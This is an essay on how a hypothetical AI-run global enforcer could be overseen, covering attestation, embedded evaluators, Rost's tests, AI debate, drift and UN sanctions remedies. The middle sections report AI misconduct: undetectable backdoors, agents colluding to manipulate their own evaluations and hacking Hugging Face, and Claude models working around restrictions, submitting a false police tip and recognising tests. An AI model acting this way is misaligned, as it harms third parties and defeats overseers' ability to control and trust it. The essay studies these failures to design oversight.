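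These methods are most useful for software whose behaviour people can work out from its code. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read as instructions. Attestation could rule out a secret substitution by showing that the model running today is the one inspectors tested, but it could not show what the model will do in situations they never tried. The same model may also behave differently when somebody changes its instructions, its tools or the data it receives. Even with wider testing, a deliberate flaw could stay hidden. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a back door that is triggered by a secret signature in the input and that no practical test of the model's answers will reveal.

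### Commitments that others can read

If outsiders can confirm which program is running, and the program is simple enough to understand, its text can serve as a promise. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium* shows how much such a promise can achieve in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so rational players who meet once both defect and get 1 each.

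Tennenholtz has the players submit programs that can read each other before acting. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program defects, so neither has a reason to change. This works without repeated play or an outside enforcer. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support a wide range of outcomes this way, as long as every player gets at least what he could guarantee himself against a hostile opponent.

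Comparing program texts is fragile, because a single extra space makes two otherwise identical programs count as different. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. An opponent that always defects against this program gets an average of only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

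The case for making the model enforcer's commitments readable is that a state deciding whether to disarm would not have to rely on the character of future officials. It could read the program that controls the weapons and see that it does nothing without a ruling, 12 votes and an unexpired term. But Tennenholtz's result assumes that the program a player reads is the one that runs, that nobody can replace it later, and that it controls what happens. Reproducible builds and attestation help with the first assumption. For the second, the council could log every new version 90 days before it takes effect. The third fails if officers can fire the weapons by hand.

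The larger difficulty is that Tennenholtz's players are equals. A player gains nothing by cheating because the victim's program defects in return, but a disarmed state cannot retaliate in a comparable way. The members could create a substitute for retaliation by supplying the enforcer's fuel and spare parts every month. A public program could release each shipment only if the attestation matched the approved software version, with a short grace period so that one faulty chip did not disable the enforcer in an emergency. Overriding the program should require a majority of members.

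Readable rules also help violators, who can use them to avoid inspection. The enforcer can publish its method for choosing sites but keep the draw secret. Before each year begins, several states would each contribute a random number, and the council would log a hash of the combined numbers. It would reveal the numbers at the end of the year so that anyone could rerun the method and check that the inspectors had visited the selected sites. Because several states would contribute, the council could not repeat the draw until the result favored its allies.

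### Inspectors inside the building

Some inspectors have to work on site, because outsiders cannot read an AI model's intentions from a hash or learn from a log what officials say to one another. In 2026 two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily began letting outside evaluators work in their offices, as bank supervisors do in the largest banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Since October it has instead given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, broad access to its internal information, and METR publishes its conclusions. The team's six members work under an enforceable contract and apart from the rest of METR, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限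 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, which it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is studying whether models might work covertly against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and the commentator Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The table compares the three sets of terms that are public in most detail, drawing on 春夏冬, Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

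| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team, except for customer data, legal advice and, normally, model architecture | Four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Publication | Needs no approval | Two reports | One report, with no results on unreleased models |
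| Host's power over the text | Can require redactions in preset categories, and decides what falls within them | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Sees the report first and can request redaction of non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | What access it really had, and whether redactions were justified | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

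OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, which let it ask assessors to delay publication. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

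METR's work at Anthropic shows what a reviewer can add by reading unpublished material. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report expressed less certainty. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In October METR reviewed another part of the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaving models was low. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. According to 春夏冬, the unpublished passages also convinced METR that some risks were higher, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested.

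A host can still withhold much of the evidence an outside assessor finds. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the preset categories it had announced in October. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined on 4 December to supply the full report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work"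 (White, 2026).

Anthropic's reason, that the information could accelerate other developers, may well be sound. But an enforcer could give an equally sound reason for nearly any redaction, so it should not judge its own reasons. The model charter could have a panel of judges from several blocs decide whether redactions are justified, and have the full report sent to security-cleared auditors who answer to the 190 members. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than nothing, but the committee is still part of the host organization.

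The inspectors could also use a Merkle tree. They would add a random number to each paragraph of the full report, hash each one, build the tree from the hashes and publish its root. The redacted version would have a hash in place of every missing paragraph. Readers would see how many paragraphs were missing and, if one came out years later, could check that nobody had rewritten it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September, before the team started work, that METR could not restrain the company. Gyges's reasons were that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR had itself disclosed the social ties. Its findings since then have not all been favourable to Anthropic, but they have not tested the point about revocation. Inspectors can also be hacked. METR (2026) reported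 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Inspectors who held an enforcer's secrets would be targets for state intelligence services.

A treaty could give the enforcer's inspectors a right of entry that the council cannot withdraw and a budget it cannot cut. Because the council would still control the doors, the inspectors could also send a short signed message to the public logs every day they were at work. If the council shut them out, the messages would stop and all 190 governments would know within a day.

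## Overseeing an AI enforcer more capable than its overseers

A daily signed message proves that inspectors are still in the building, but not that they understand what they see. If AI systems far more capable than the inspectors did the enforcer's work, the inspectors could read every file and still be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one. Rost examines the extreme form of this problem.

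### Rost's six tests

Rost calls the arrangement a "bounded superintelligent authority". The system's cognitive abilities substantially exceed those of any person or institution across a broad range of government matters. Its office has the limits described earlier, which separate a narrow mandate from world government. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate, because no institutional design would help against a system that didn't try.

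Rost applies six tests to this authority, after trying each one on an existing institution.

| Test | Question | Existing institution | Result for the AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the people it governs assess the reasons for its decisions? | COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending | Fails, because nobody could follow the reasons |
| Accountability | Can a forum see its conduct, question it and impose consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
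| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who held office for six months at most | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest and control what it does? | The European Commission | Fails, because the gap in ability is itself uncontrolled power |
| Subsidiarity | Does it handle only what lower levels cannot? | The EU rule that lets national parliaments object to draft laws | Fails, because success invites a wider mandate |
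| Resilience | Can everyone else cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after the 2008 crisis | Fails, because everything depends on one system |

Rost calls the four failures structural, meaning that they would persist however engineers built the system. The legitimacy failure rests on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores when sentencing, although the developer of COMPAS kept its method secret. The scores were opaque, a problem that disclosure or better tools could fix. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with full access, and Rost expects this of a system whose whole advantage is thinking in ways that people cannot.

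The subsidiarity failure could happen without any breach of the charter. National legislatures might keep giving the system new tasks because it did the old ones well. In an emergency, it might act outside its mandate, succeed, and win approval afterwards. The limits of its mandate might also be too vague to enforce. Rost proposes a charter that is hard to amend, emergency procedures agreed in advance, and independent judges to rule on where the limits lie.

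Rost therefore thinks better design might solve the problems of subsidiarity and resilience, the latter perhaps by having several AI systems check one another. Legitimacy and non-domination need new theory, because political philosophers have never had to say whether a justification counts if its audience cannot follow it, or what it means to control something that outperforms its controllers at everything. Rost concedes that if the AI's reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, legitimacy would become a technical problem too.

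### Why the checks on a central bank would fail together

Few legislators could run a central bank's economic models, yet legislatures hold central banks to account. The bank publishes minutes, its governor testifies before legislators whose staff economists can probe the bank's reasoning, and politicians choose the next governor. These checks can make up for one another's weaknesses. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators may still question the governor closely at a hearing, and a governor who handles hearings well may lose the job after prices rise sharply.

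Rost's central argument is that all three checks depend on outsiders being able to judge the system's work. Without that ability, they cannot make sense of disclosed records or tell a sound justification from a merely plausible one. They also do not know when to impose a sanction, and a sufficiently capable system might evade it anyway. If, for illustration, each check independently caught 70 per cent of abuses, 2.7 per cent would escape all three. If the checks worked only on decisions that the overseers understood, and they understood one in five, about 80 per cent would escape. Rost expects legitimacy and non-domination to fail along with accountability because they depend on the same ability.

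A critic could say that Rost rigged the result by taking the tests from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand their rulers, and applying them to something defined as beyond understanding. Rost answers that a rigged framework would not give mixed results for existing institutions, as these tests do. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but an incomprehensible system still fails the legitimacy test almost by definition. The finding that the checks all depend on the same thing is more useful than the verdict.

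The argument is weakest on sanctions, because legislators who replace a central bank governor over inflation need to know how much prices rose, not how the bank's models work. The checks fail together only where outsiders cannot judge the results any better than the reasoning. Rost partly accepts this and suggests that such a system should work only in areas where people can assess outcomes. But Rost warns that a very capable system could shape the measures people use to judge it, and could change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it.

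### Checking is often easier than discovering

A weak overseer can sometimes supervise a much stronger worker because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to read it.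 The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but a statement is far shorter than a proof.

Objective tests allow the same division of labour in AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. The best of these beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues contrast this with work that only fallible human judgment can assess, where an AI researcher's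 errors could go unnoticed.

Some of the enforcer's decisions resemble a proof much more than others do.

| Decision | What settles it | How well people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the order have a ruling, 12 votes and an unexpired term? | Signatures and dates | Completely, within minutes |
| Did the material exceed the charter's limit? | Measuring a sample | Almost completely, if the sample is genuine |
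| Was the plant making weapons or vaccines? | Equipment, records and intentions | Partly, and experts may disagree |
| Is a country free of hidden plants? | Every place where one could be | Only by searching again |
| Was the force necessary and proportionate? | What would have happened otherwise, and how much risk justifies a death | No measurement settles it |

An AI system might have to compare millions of satellite images to find an illegal stockpile, while a technician could weigh and test a sample from it in an afternoon. Because someone could swap the sample, inspectors from rival blocs should collect it together and send parts of it to several laboratories. Accusations are also easier to check than acquittals. If the system reports 12 illegal plants, people can visit all 12, but they would not know to visit a thirteenth that it left out.

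Proportionality is especially hard for overseers to judge. Suppose the system estimates a 30 per cent chance that a plant will produce a weapon that kills a million people, and that a strike would kill 400. The expected toll of waiting is 300,000, so the strike looks justified. If the true chance were 0.01 per cent, the expected toll would be 100, and the strike would do more harm than good. People can check the multiplication and count the dead afterwards, but once the plant is destroyed, nobody can observe what it would have done. The justification therefore depends on a probability that only the system can estimate.

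Overseers can at least test whether such estimates deserve trust. The system could log the probability of a violation before each inspection, and inspectors could record what they find. If it gives 90 per cent for each of 50 sites and inspectors find violations at only 35, the chance of accurate forecasts doing that badly is less than one in 10,000. A good record on inspections would still be weak evidence that its estimates for strikes are reliable, because strikes are rare and differ from inspections in the ways that matter.

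Decisions that people cannot check should stay with human judges, but this protects less than it seems to. The Wisconsin court let COMPAS advise a judge without determining the sentence. Rost doubts that the distinction between advising and deciding could hold if the system were far more capable than the judge, because a judge with no independent view of the case has little basis for rejecting the advice. The charter could instead make more decisions checkable, for example by forbidding a strike unless inspectors hold a sample above a stated limit or the state has refused them entry. Such a rule would sometimes stop a justified strike, but people could apply it without relying on the system's judgment.

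### Setting AI systems to check one another

Rost analyses a single system because it is the simplest case, and says that several systems with different objectives might do better on resilience and non-domination. Such systems could also help people judge an enforcer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. In their small test, the judge was a program that had to name a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89 per cent of the time when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The debaters could not forge pixels, and people judging an enforcer would also need evidence that could not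 be forged.

The other use of several systems is to count their votes, which works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspected plants are illegal, and that each AI system condemns 90 per cent of the illegal plants and 10 per cent of the lawful ones. When one system condemns a plant, the chance that it is illegal is about 32 per cent. If three independent systems all condemn it, the chance rises to about 97 per cent. If the three are copies that always agree, it stays at 32 per cent, although the judges would see a unanimous vote. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of model, and recording each reviewer's judgment before it sees the others'. The council could do this by logging a hash of each verdict.

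Systems that make different mistakes might still cooperate against the people relying on them. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to work in isolation, found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation worked. Anthropic has described simulated cases in which a model acted against its user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The OpenAI agents came from one developer and shared a goal, so systems from rival developers might be less likely to cooperate. But a designer should assume that they will find a way to communicate if one exists, and keep the systems' computers on separate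 networks under separate staff.

### How an AI enforcer could drift

An AI enforcer could also depart from its mandate gradually, without a hidden loyalty or a faction behind the change. Engineers would have to retrain it from time to time, for instance to recognise new ways of disguising a plant. Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and that stronger models are more vulnerable. Retraining the enforcer on one region's factories might therefore change how it treats prisoners or reports its own errors.

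The enforcer's behaviour could also drift if it came to interpret the same charter differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents discussing a written specification of how they should behave, then gave them the usual training in good conduct. Models given identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Whoever writes the training commentary on the charter could therefore change what the enforcer does without changing the prohibition. The council should have to publish the commentary in advance, just as it publishes detailed rules.

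Even an unaltered model can drift from its purpose when the world changes. Suppose only weapon-makers bought a certain pump when engineers trained the system. If breweries start buying it ten years later, the system will begin to flag brewers as weapon-makers.

Fixed test cases can reveal changes caused by retraining and reinterpretation. At the founding, judges could agree on verdicts for 1,000 cases and seal them, and the testing office could run every new version on these cases before it goes into use. The office should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. If it compared each version only with its predecessor and tolerated changes of up to 5 per cent, an update that flagged 3 per cent more sites than the last would pass, but after 20 such updates the enforcer would flag about 80 per cent more sites than at the start.

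Comparing versions also spares the human judges most of the reading. If the old and new versions agree on 975 of 1,000 cases, people need to review only the other 25. Suppose the new version condemns a state that the old one cleared in 20 of these, and does the reverse in five. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of 20 or more being condemnations would be about one in 500. Total accuracy might barely change despite such a shift. The judges should review the 25 cases without knowing which version gave which answer, since some of the changes may be improvements. This review would miss errors that both versions share.

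Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for models in ordinary use. It analysed 300,000 real conversations and placed the values each model expressed on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Such scales can show that a new model differs from an old one, but not which is better, and conversations about careers and friendships are a poor guide to how a model would decide whether to use force.

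Fixed cases would miss the brewery problem, because an unaltered model gives the same answers to old questions. The testing office would need new cases each year, decided by people before the system sees them. The system might also recognise a test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld full results from three families of extreme scenarios. The model's output had often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to match its behaviour in reality. The office should therefore draw its cases from closed inspection files and run the original version alongside the current one on live work.

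### How present systems behave

Current AI systems are well short of Rost's extreme case, but their developers already have trouble noticing what the systems do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting at data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

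On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about the murder, it submitted a tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police more than a week after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

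A list of forbidden acts will always have gaps like this one, so the model enforcer's systems should have a list of permitted acts and stop before doing anything else. The Claude models often failed to stop. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction. An AI inspector with the same habit might break into a laboratory's computers after being refused entry.

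Late detection partly reflects the volume of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 test records found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It missed a fourth, from January, which staff found only because they had begun assembling records in August for an outside reader, METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. That search found no further cases as serious. A person reading one record a minute would need about 77 working years to get through the 9.2 million, so overseers have to use AI to check AI. But when Claude reviews Claude, the two may share the blind spots that Törnberg describes.

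Serious incidents were rare across those records but far more common in one demanding setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An enforcer's AI would have wide access and work against people trying to keep it out, conditions closer to that test than to ordinary use.

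Better training may not close the gap soon. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post for Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An enforcer will face its most dangerous decisions in situations that nobody has rehearsed. Earlier that year, though, Anthropic had found that teaching models the principles behind good conduct carried over to quite different situations better than giving them examples of good conduct alone. That favours training the enforcer's systems on the reasons for its charter as well as on its rules.

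Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI finds the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Overseers who rely on reading a system's reasoning can already see less of how it reaches its decisions. Anthropic's researchers are working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Until such tools are reliable, the enforcer's systems should carry out only actions that outsiders can check from physical evidence, and every contact with an outside computer or person should leave a record held by someone other than the enforcer.

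## Giving states and people a remedy when they cannot leave

If the enforcer wrongly seals a factory, an outside record of what it did is of little use to the owner unless somebody will hear her complaint and can make the enforcer act on it. Under an ordinary government, she could also move her business abroad. The model enforcer's reach is global, so its charter has to make up for the loss of that option.

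### Exit and voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a firm, school or state that gets worse: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and objecting. According to Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously*, Hirschman thought of the two as a hydraulic system, in which pressure that escapes through exit no longer drives voice. When dissatisfied parents move their children to private schools, for example, public school officials may welcome the drop in complaints. By the same reasoning, members of a monopoly should object more, because they have no other way to improve their situation.

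Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion from a game between a government and a citizen. The government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with the loss. Leaving is worth *E* to her, and protesting lowers her payoff by *c*. If she protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores her, in which case she can still leave or stay. A citizen who stays is worth *L* to the government, perhaps because she votes for it or invests her money.

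The table shows what each side ends up with when *L* is 1.5 and a protest costs 0.2.

| Outcome | Citizen, if *E* = 0.3 | Citizen, if *E* = −0.5 | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| She puts up with it | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| She leaves at once | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| She protests and the government gives way | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she leaves | 0.1 | −0.7 | 1 |
| She protests, the government ignores her, and she stays | −0.2 | −0.2 | 2.5 |

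Suppose *E* is 0.3. A citizen whose protest has failed will leave, because 0.1 is better than −0.2. The government would then get 1, but it would get 1.5 by giving in, so it gives in. The citizen can foresee this, so she protests and gets 0.8.

If *E* is −0.5, she will stay even after a failed protest, because −0.2 is better than −0.7. The government can ignore her and keep both her and what it took, for a total of 2.5. She can foresee this too, so she says nothing. The government would not give way even if it needed her much more, because with *L* at 100 it would get 101 by ignoring her and 100 by giving way.

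The government gives way only if *E* is above 0 and *L* is above 1. The citizen's ability to leave is not enough, because a government that values her loyalty at 0.5 would rather keep what it took and let her go.

Clark and colleagues warn that silence is hard to interpret. In a version of their model where the government first decides whether to take anything, a government that depends on its citizens takes nothing from those who could leave. The most powerful people are then silent because they don't need to protest, and the weakest because they know it is useless. East Germans seemed loyal for decades, and most observers thought their government did not depend on them. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and within months they were protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. If the model enforcer received no complaints, it might be treating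 everyone well, or people might have given up.

Schoppa objects that the game leaves out how people come to protest together. In his example, a dictator considers raising the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or buy it elsewhere, so the increase may push everyone into the streets at once. A ruler who does not know how much people will bear can learn it from early protests and pull back before a revolt. Schoppa concludes that rulers respond both when leaving is easy and when it is impossible, and that people are worst off in between, when some leave and the rest never organise. He adds that researchers still need to test this.

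The disagreement depends partly on why the harm happened. Clark and colleagues point out that Hirschman had in mind accidental decline, which managers would fix if they knew about it, whereas their own game starts with a deliberate act. A complaint might well persuade the enforcer to unseal a brewery that its software misidentified as a weapons plant. But if a council had sealed the brewery to punish the owner's government, a complaint would not persuade it unless ignoring the complaint harmed the council. Mass protest is also a weaker threat to an enforcer whose headquarters and troops are on another continent.

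Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of loyalty as exit in this game, including emigrating, moving investments or voting for someone else. States under a single enforcer could stop funding it, recall their staff or refuse to carry out its orders. The UN's terrorism sanctions show how much that kind of refusal can achieve.

### Punishment without a hearing

In 1999 the Security Council ordered every state to freeze the assets of the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan. It later extended the order to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida and their associates. A committee of the Council's fifteen members kept the list of names, which grew to several hundred after the attacks of September 2001. When a government proposed a name, the committee added it unless a member objected within a short deadline. The committee did not have to show anyone evidence or hear the person concerned. A listed person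 could only ask his own government, or that of the country where he lived, to take up his case, and his name came off only if all fifteen members agreed.

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001. The European Union copied the list into its own law, which froze his assets throughout the EU. He denied supporting terrorism and sued. In 2005 the EU's lower court ruled that it could test the freeze only against the few rules that bind even the Security Council, because a fuller review would amount to judging the Council.

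On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It reviewed the EU regulation that carried out the Council's resolution, without claiming any power over the resolution itself, and held that the regulation breached Kadi's rights to a hearing, judicial review and property. The Court accepted that a first freeze has to come without warning, since the money would otherwise disappear, but held that the person must be able to challenge it afterwards. It gave the EU three months to repair the regulation.

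The EU obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and froze his assets again. The lower court annulled this second freeze in September 2010 because Kadi had seen none of the evidence and the EU had not seriously considered his reply. The EU and several governments appealed. On 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment. It held that the EU must be able to prove at least one of its reasons for the freeze, and that it had not done so. The UN had removed Kadi from its list nine months earlier.

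The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a human rights convention covering most of Europe, reached a similar position in two cases against Switzerland. One concerned Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman who lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. Because the UN list carried a travel ban, Switzerland would not let him cross its territory, and for at least six years he could hardly leave the enclave. Swiss investigators closed their case against him in 2005 without charges, but the UN committee kept him on the list until 2009. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the Court held that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban and had not used that freedom to protect his private and family life. It also held that he had no effective remedy because the Swiss courts had refused to examine the listing.

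Khalaf Al-Dulimi was on a different UN list, for people connected with Saddam Hussein's government, and Switzerland had begun to confiscate his assets. In *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016) the Court held that nothing in the Council's resolution expressly forbade Swiss judges to check whether a listing was arbitrary, so they should have checked. This let the Court avoid declaring that human rights prevail over the Council. The Council could still expressly forbid such checks, and the Court left open what would happen then.

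### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009, fifteen months after the first *Kadi* judgment, the Council created an independent Ombudsperson whom people on the al-Qaida list could petition directly. According to the Charity & Security Network, the office can gather information and talk to the petitioner and to the states and organisations concerned. At first the office could only report what it had learned, and the committee still had to agree unanimously to remove a name.

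In June 2011, nine months after Kadi's second victory, the Council let the Ombudsperson recommend removing names from the list. A single member could previously block a removal, but a name the Ombudsperson recommends removing now comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members vote to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council itself. Suppose that each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to keep a particular name. Under the old rule, the chance that at least one would block removal was 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79 per cent. Under the new rule, the chance that all fifteen would vote to keep it is negligible. A referral could still keep a name on the list, because the permanent members can use their vetoes in the Council, but no member made one in the office's first decade.

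According to the United Nations, the Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, declined at about this time to predict whether the stronger office would satisfy European courts, but said she aimed to use her powers as aggressively as she could. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that, despite the improvements, the UN procedure still did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

The office has nonetheless helped most of the people who used it. The table combines three of its United Nations reports: *Letter dated 7 August 2017 from the Ombudsperson* (2017), *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024) and *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (2025).

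| Up to | Cases decided | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 73 | 57 | 16 |
| September 2024 | 102 | 71 | 31 |
| March 2025 | 105 | 72 | 33 |

The committee refused 22 per cent of the requests it decided before August 2017 and 53 per cent of those it decided in the following seven and a half years. The weakest listings may have been removed first, since governments had added many of the early names in a hurry. States may also have learned to support new listings with better evidence, or later Ombudspersons may have been stricter. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

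At least one more request has succeeded since then. Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* records a removal through the office on 9 June 2025. Three more names came off the list on 24 October 2026, according to *October 26, 2026* (2026) by Mr. Sanctions, a site that tracks sanctions. But the committee also removes names without a petition, so these three may not have gone through the office.

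### What the office cannot do

The Ombudsperson cannot suspend a sanction while considering a petition. In one recent successful case, the committee received the petition in December 2023 and removed the name in February 2025, so the petitioner remained under sanctions for almost 14 months while waiting. The Ombudsperson also considers whether the listing is justified now, not whether it was justified originally, and cannot award compensation for the years the petitioner spent on the list.

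The office depends on governments for evidence but cannot compel them to provide it. In the two cases that ended between late March and September 2024, seven states did not answer its requests. Only 22 agreements or arrangements, plus one made for a single case, give it access to classified information. The full report on each case is confidential. Petitioners receive a redacted version, and the public sees only the names removed from the list.

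The office itself is not secure. The United Nations' *Letter dated 28 March 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024) explains that the UN has never made the office a separate body and employs the Ombudsperson as a consultant. Informal arrangements protect the office's independence, but they depend on the goodwill of current officials.

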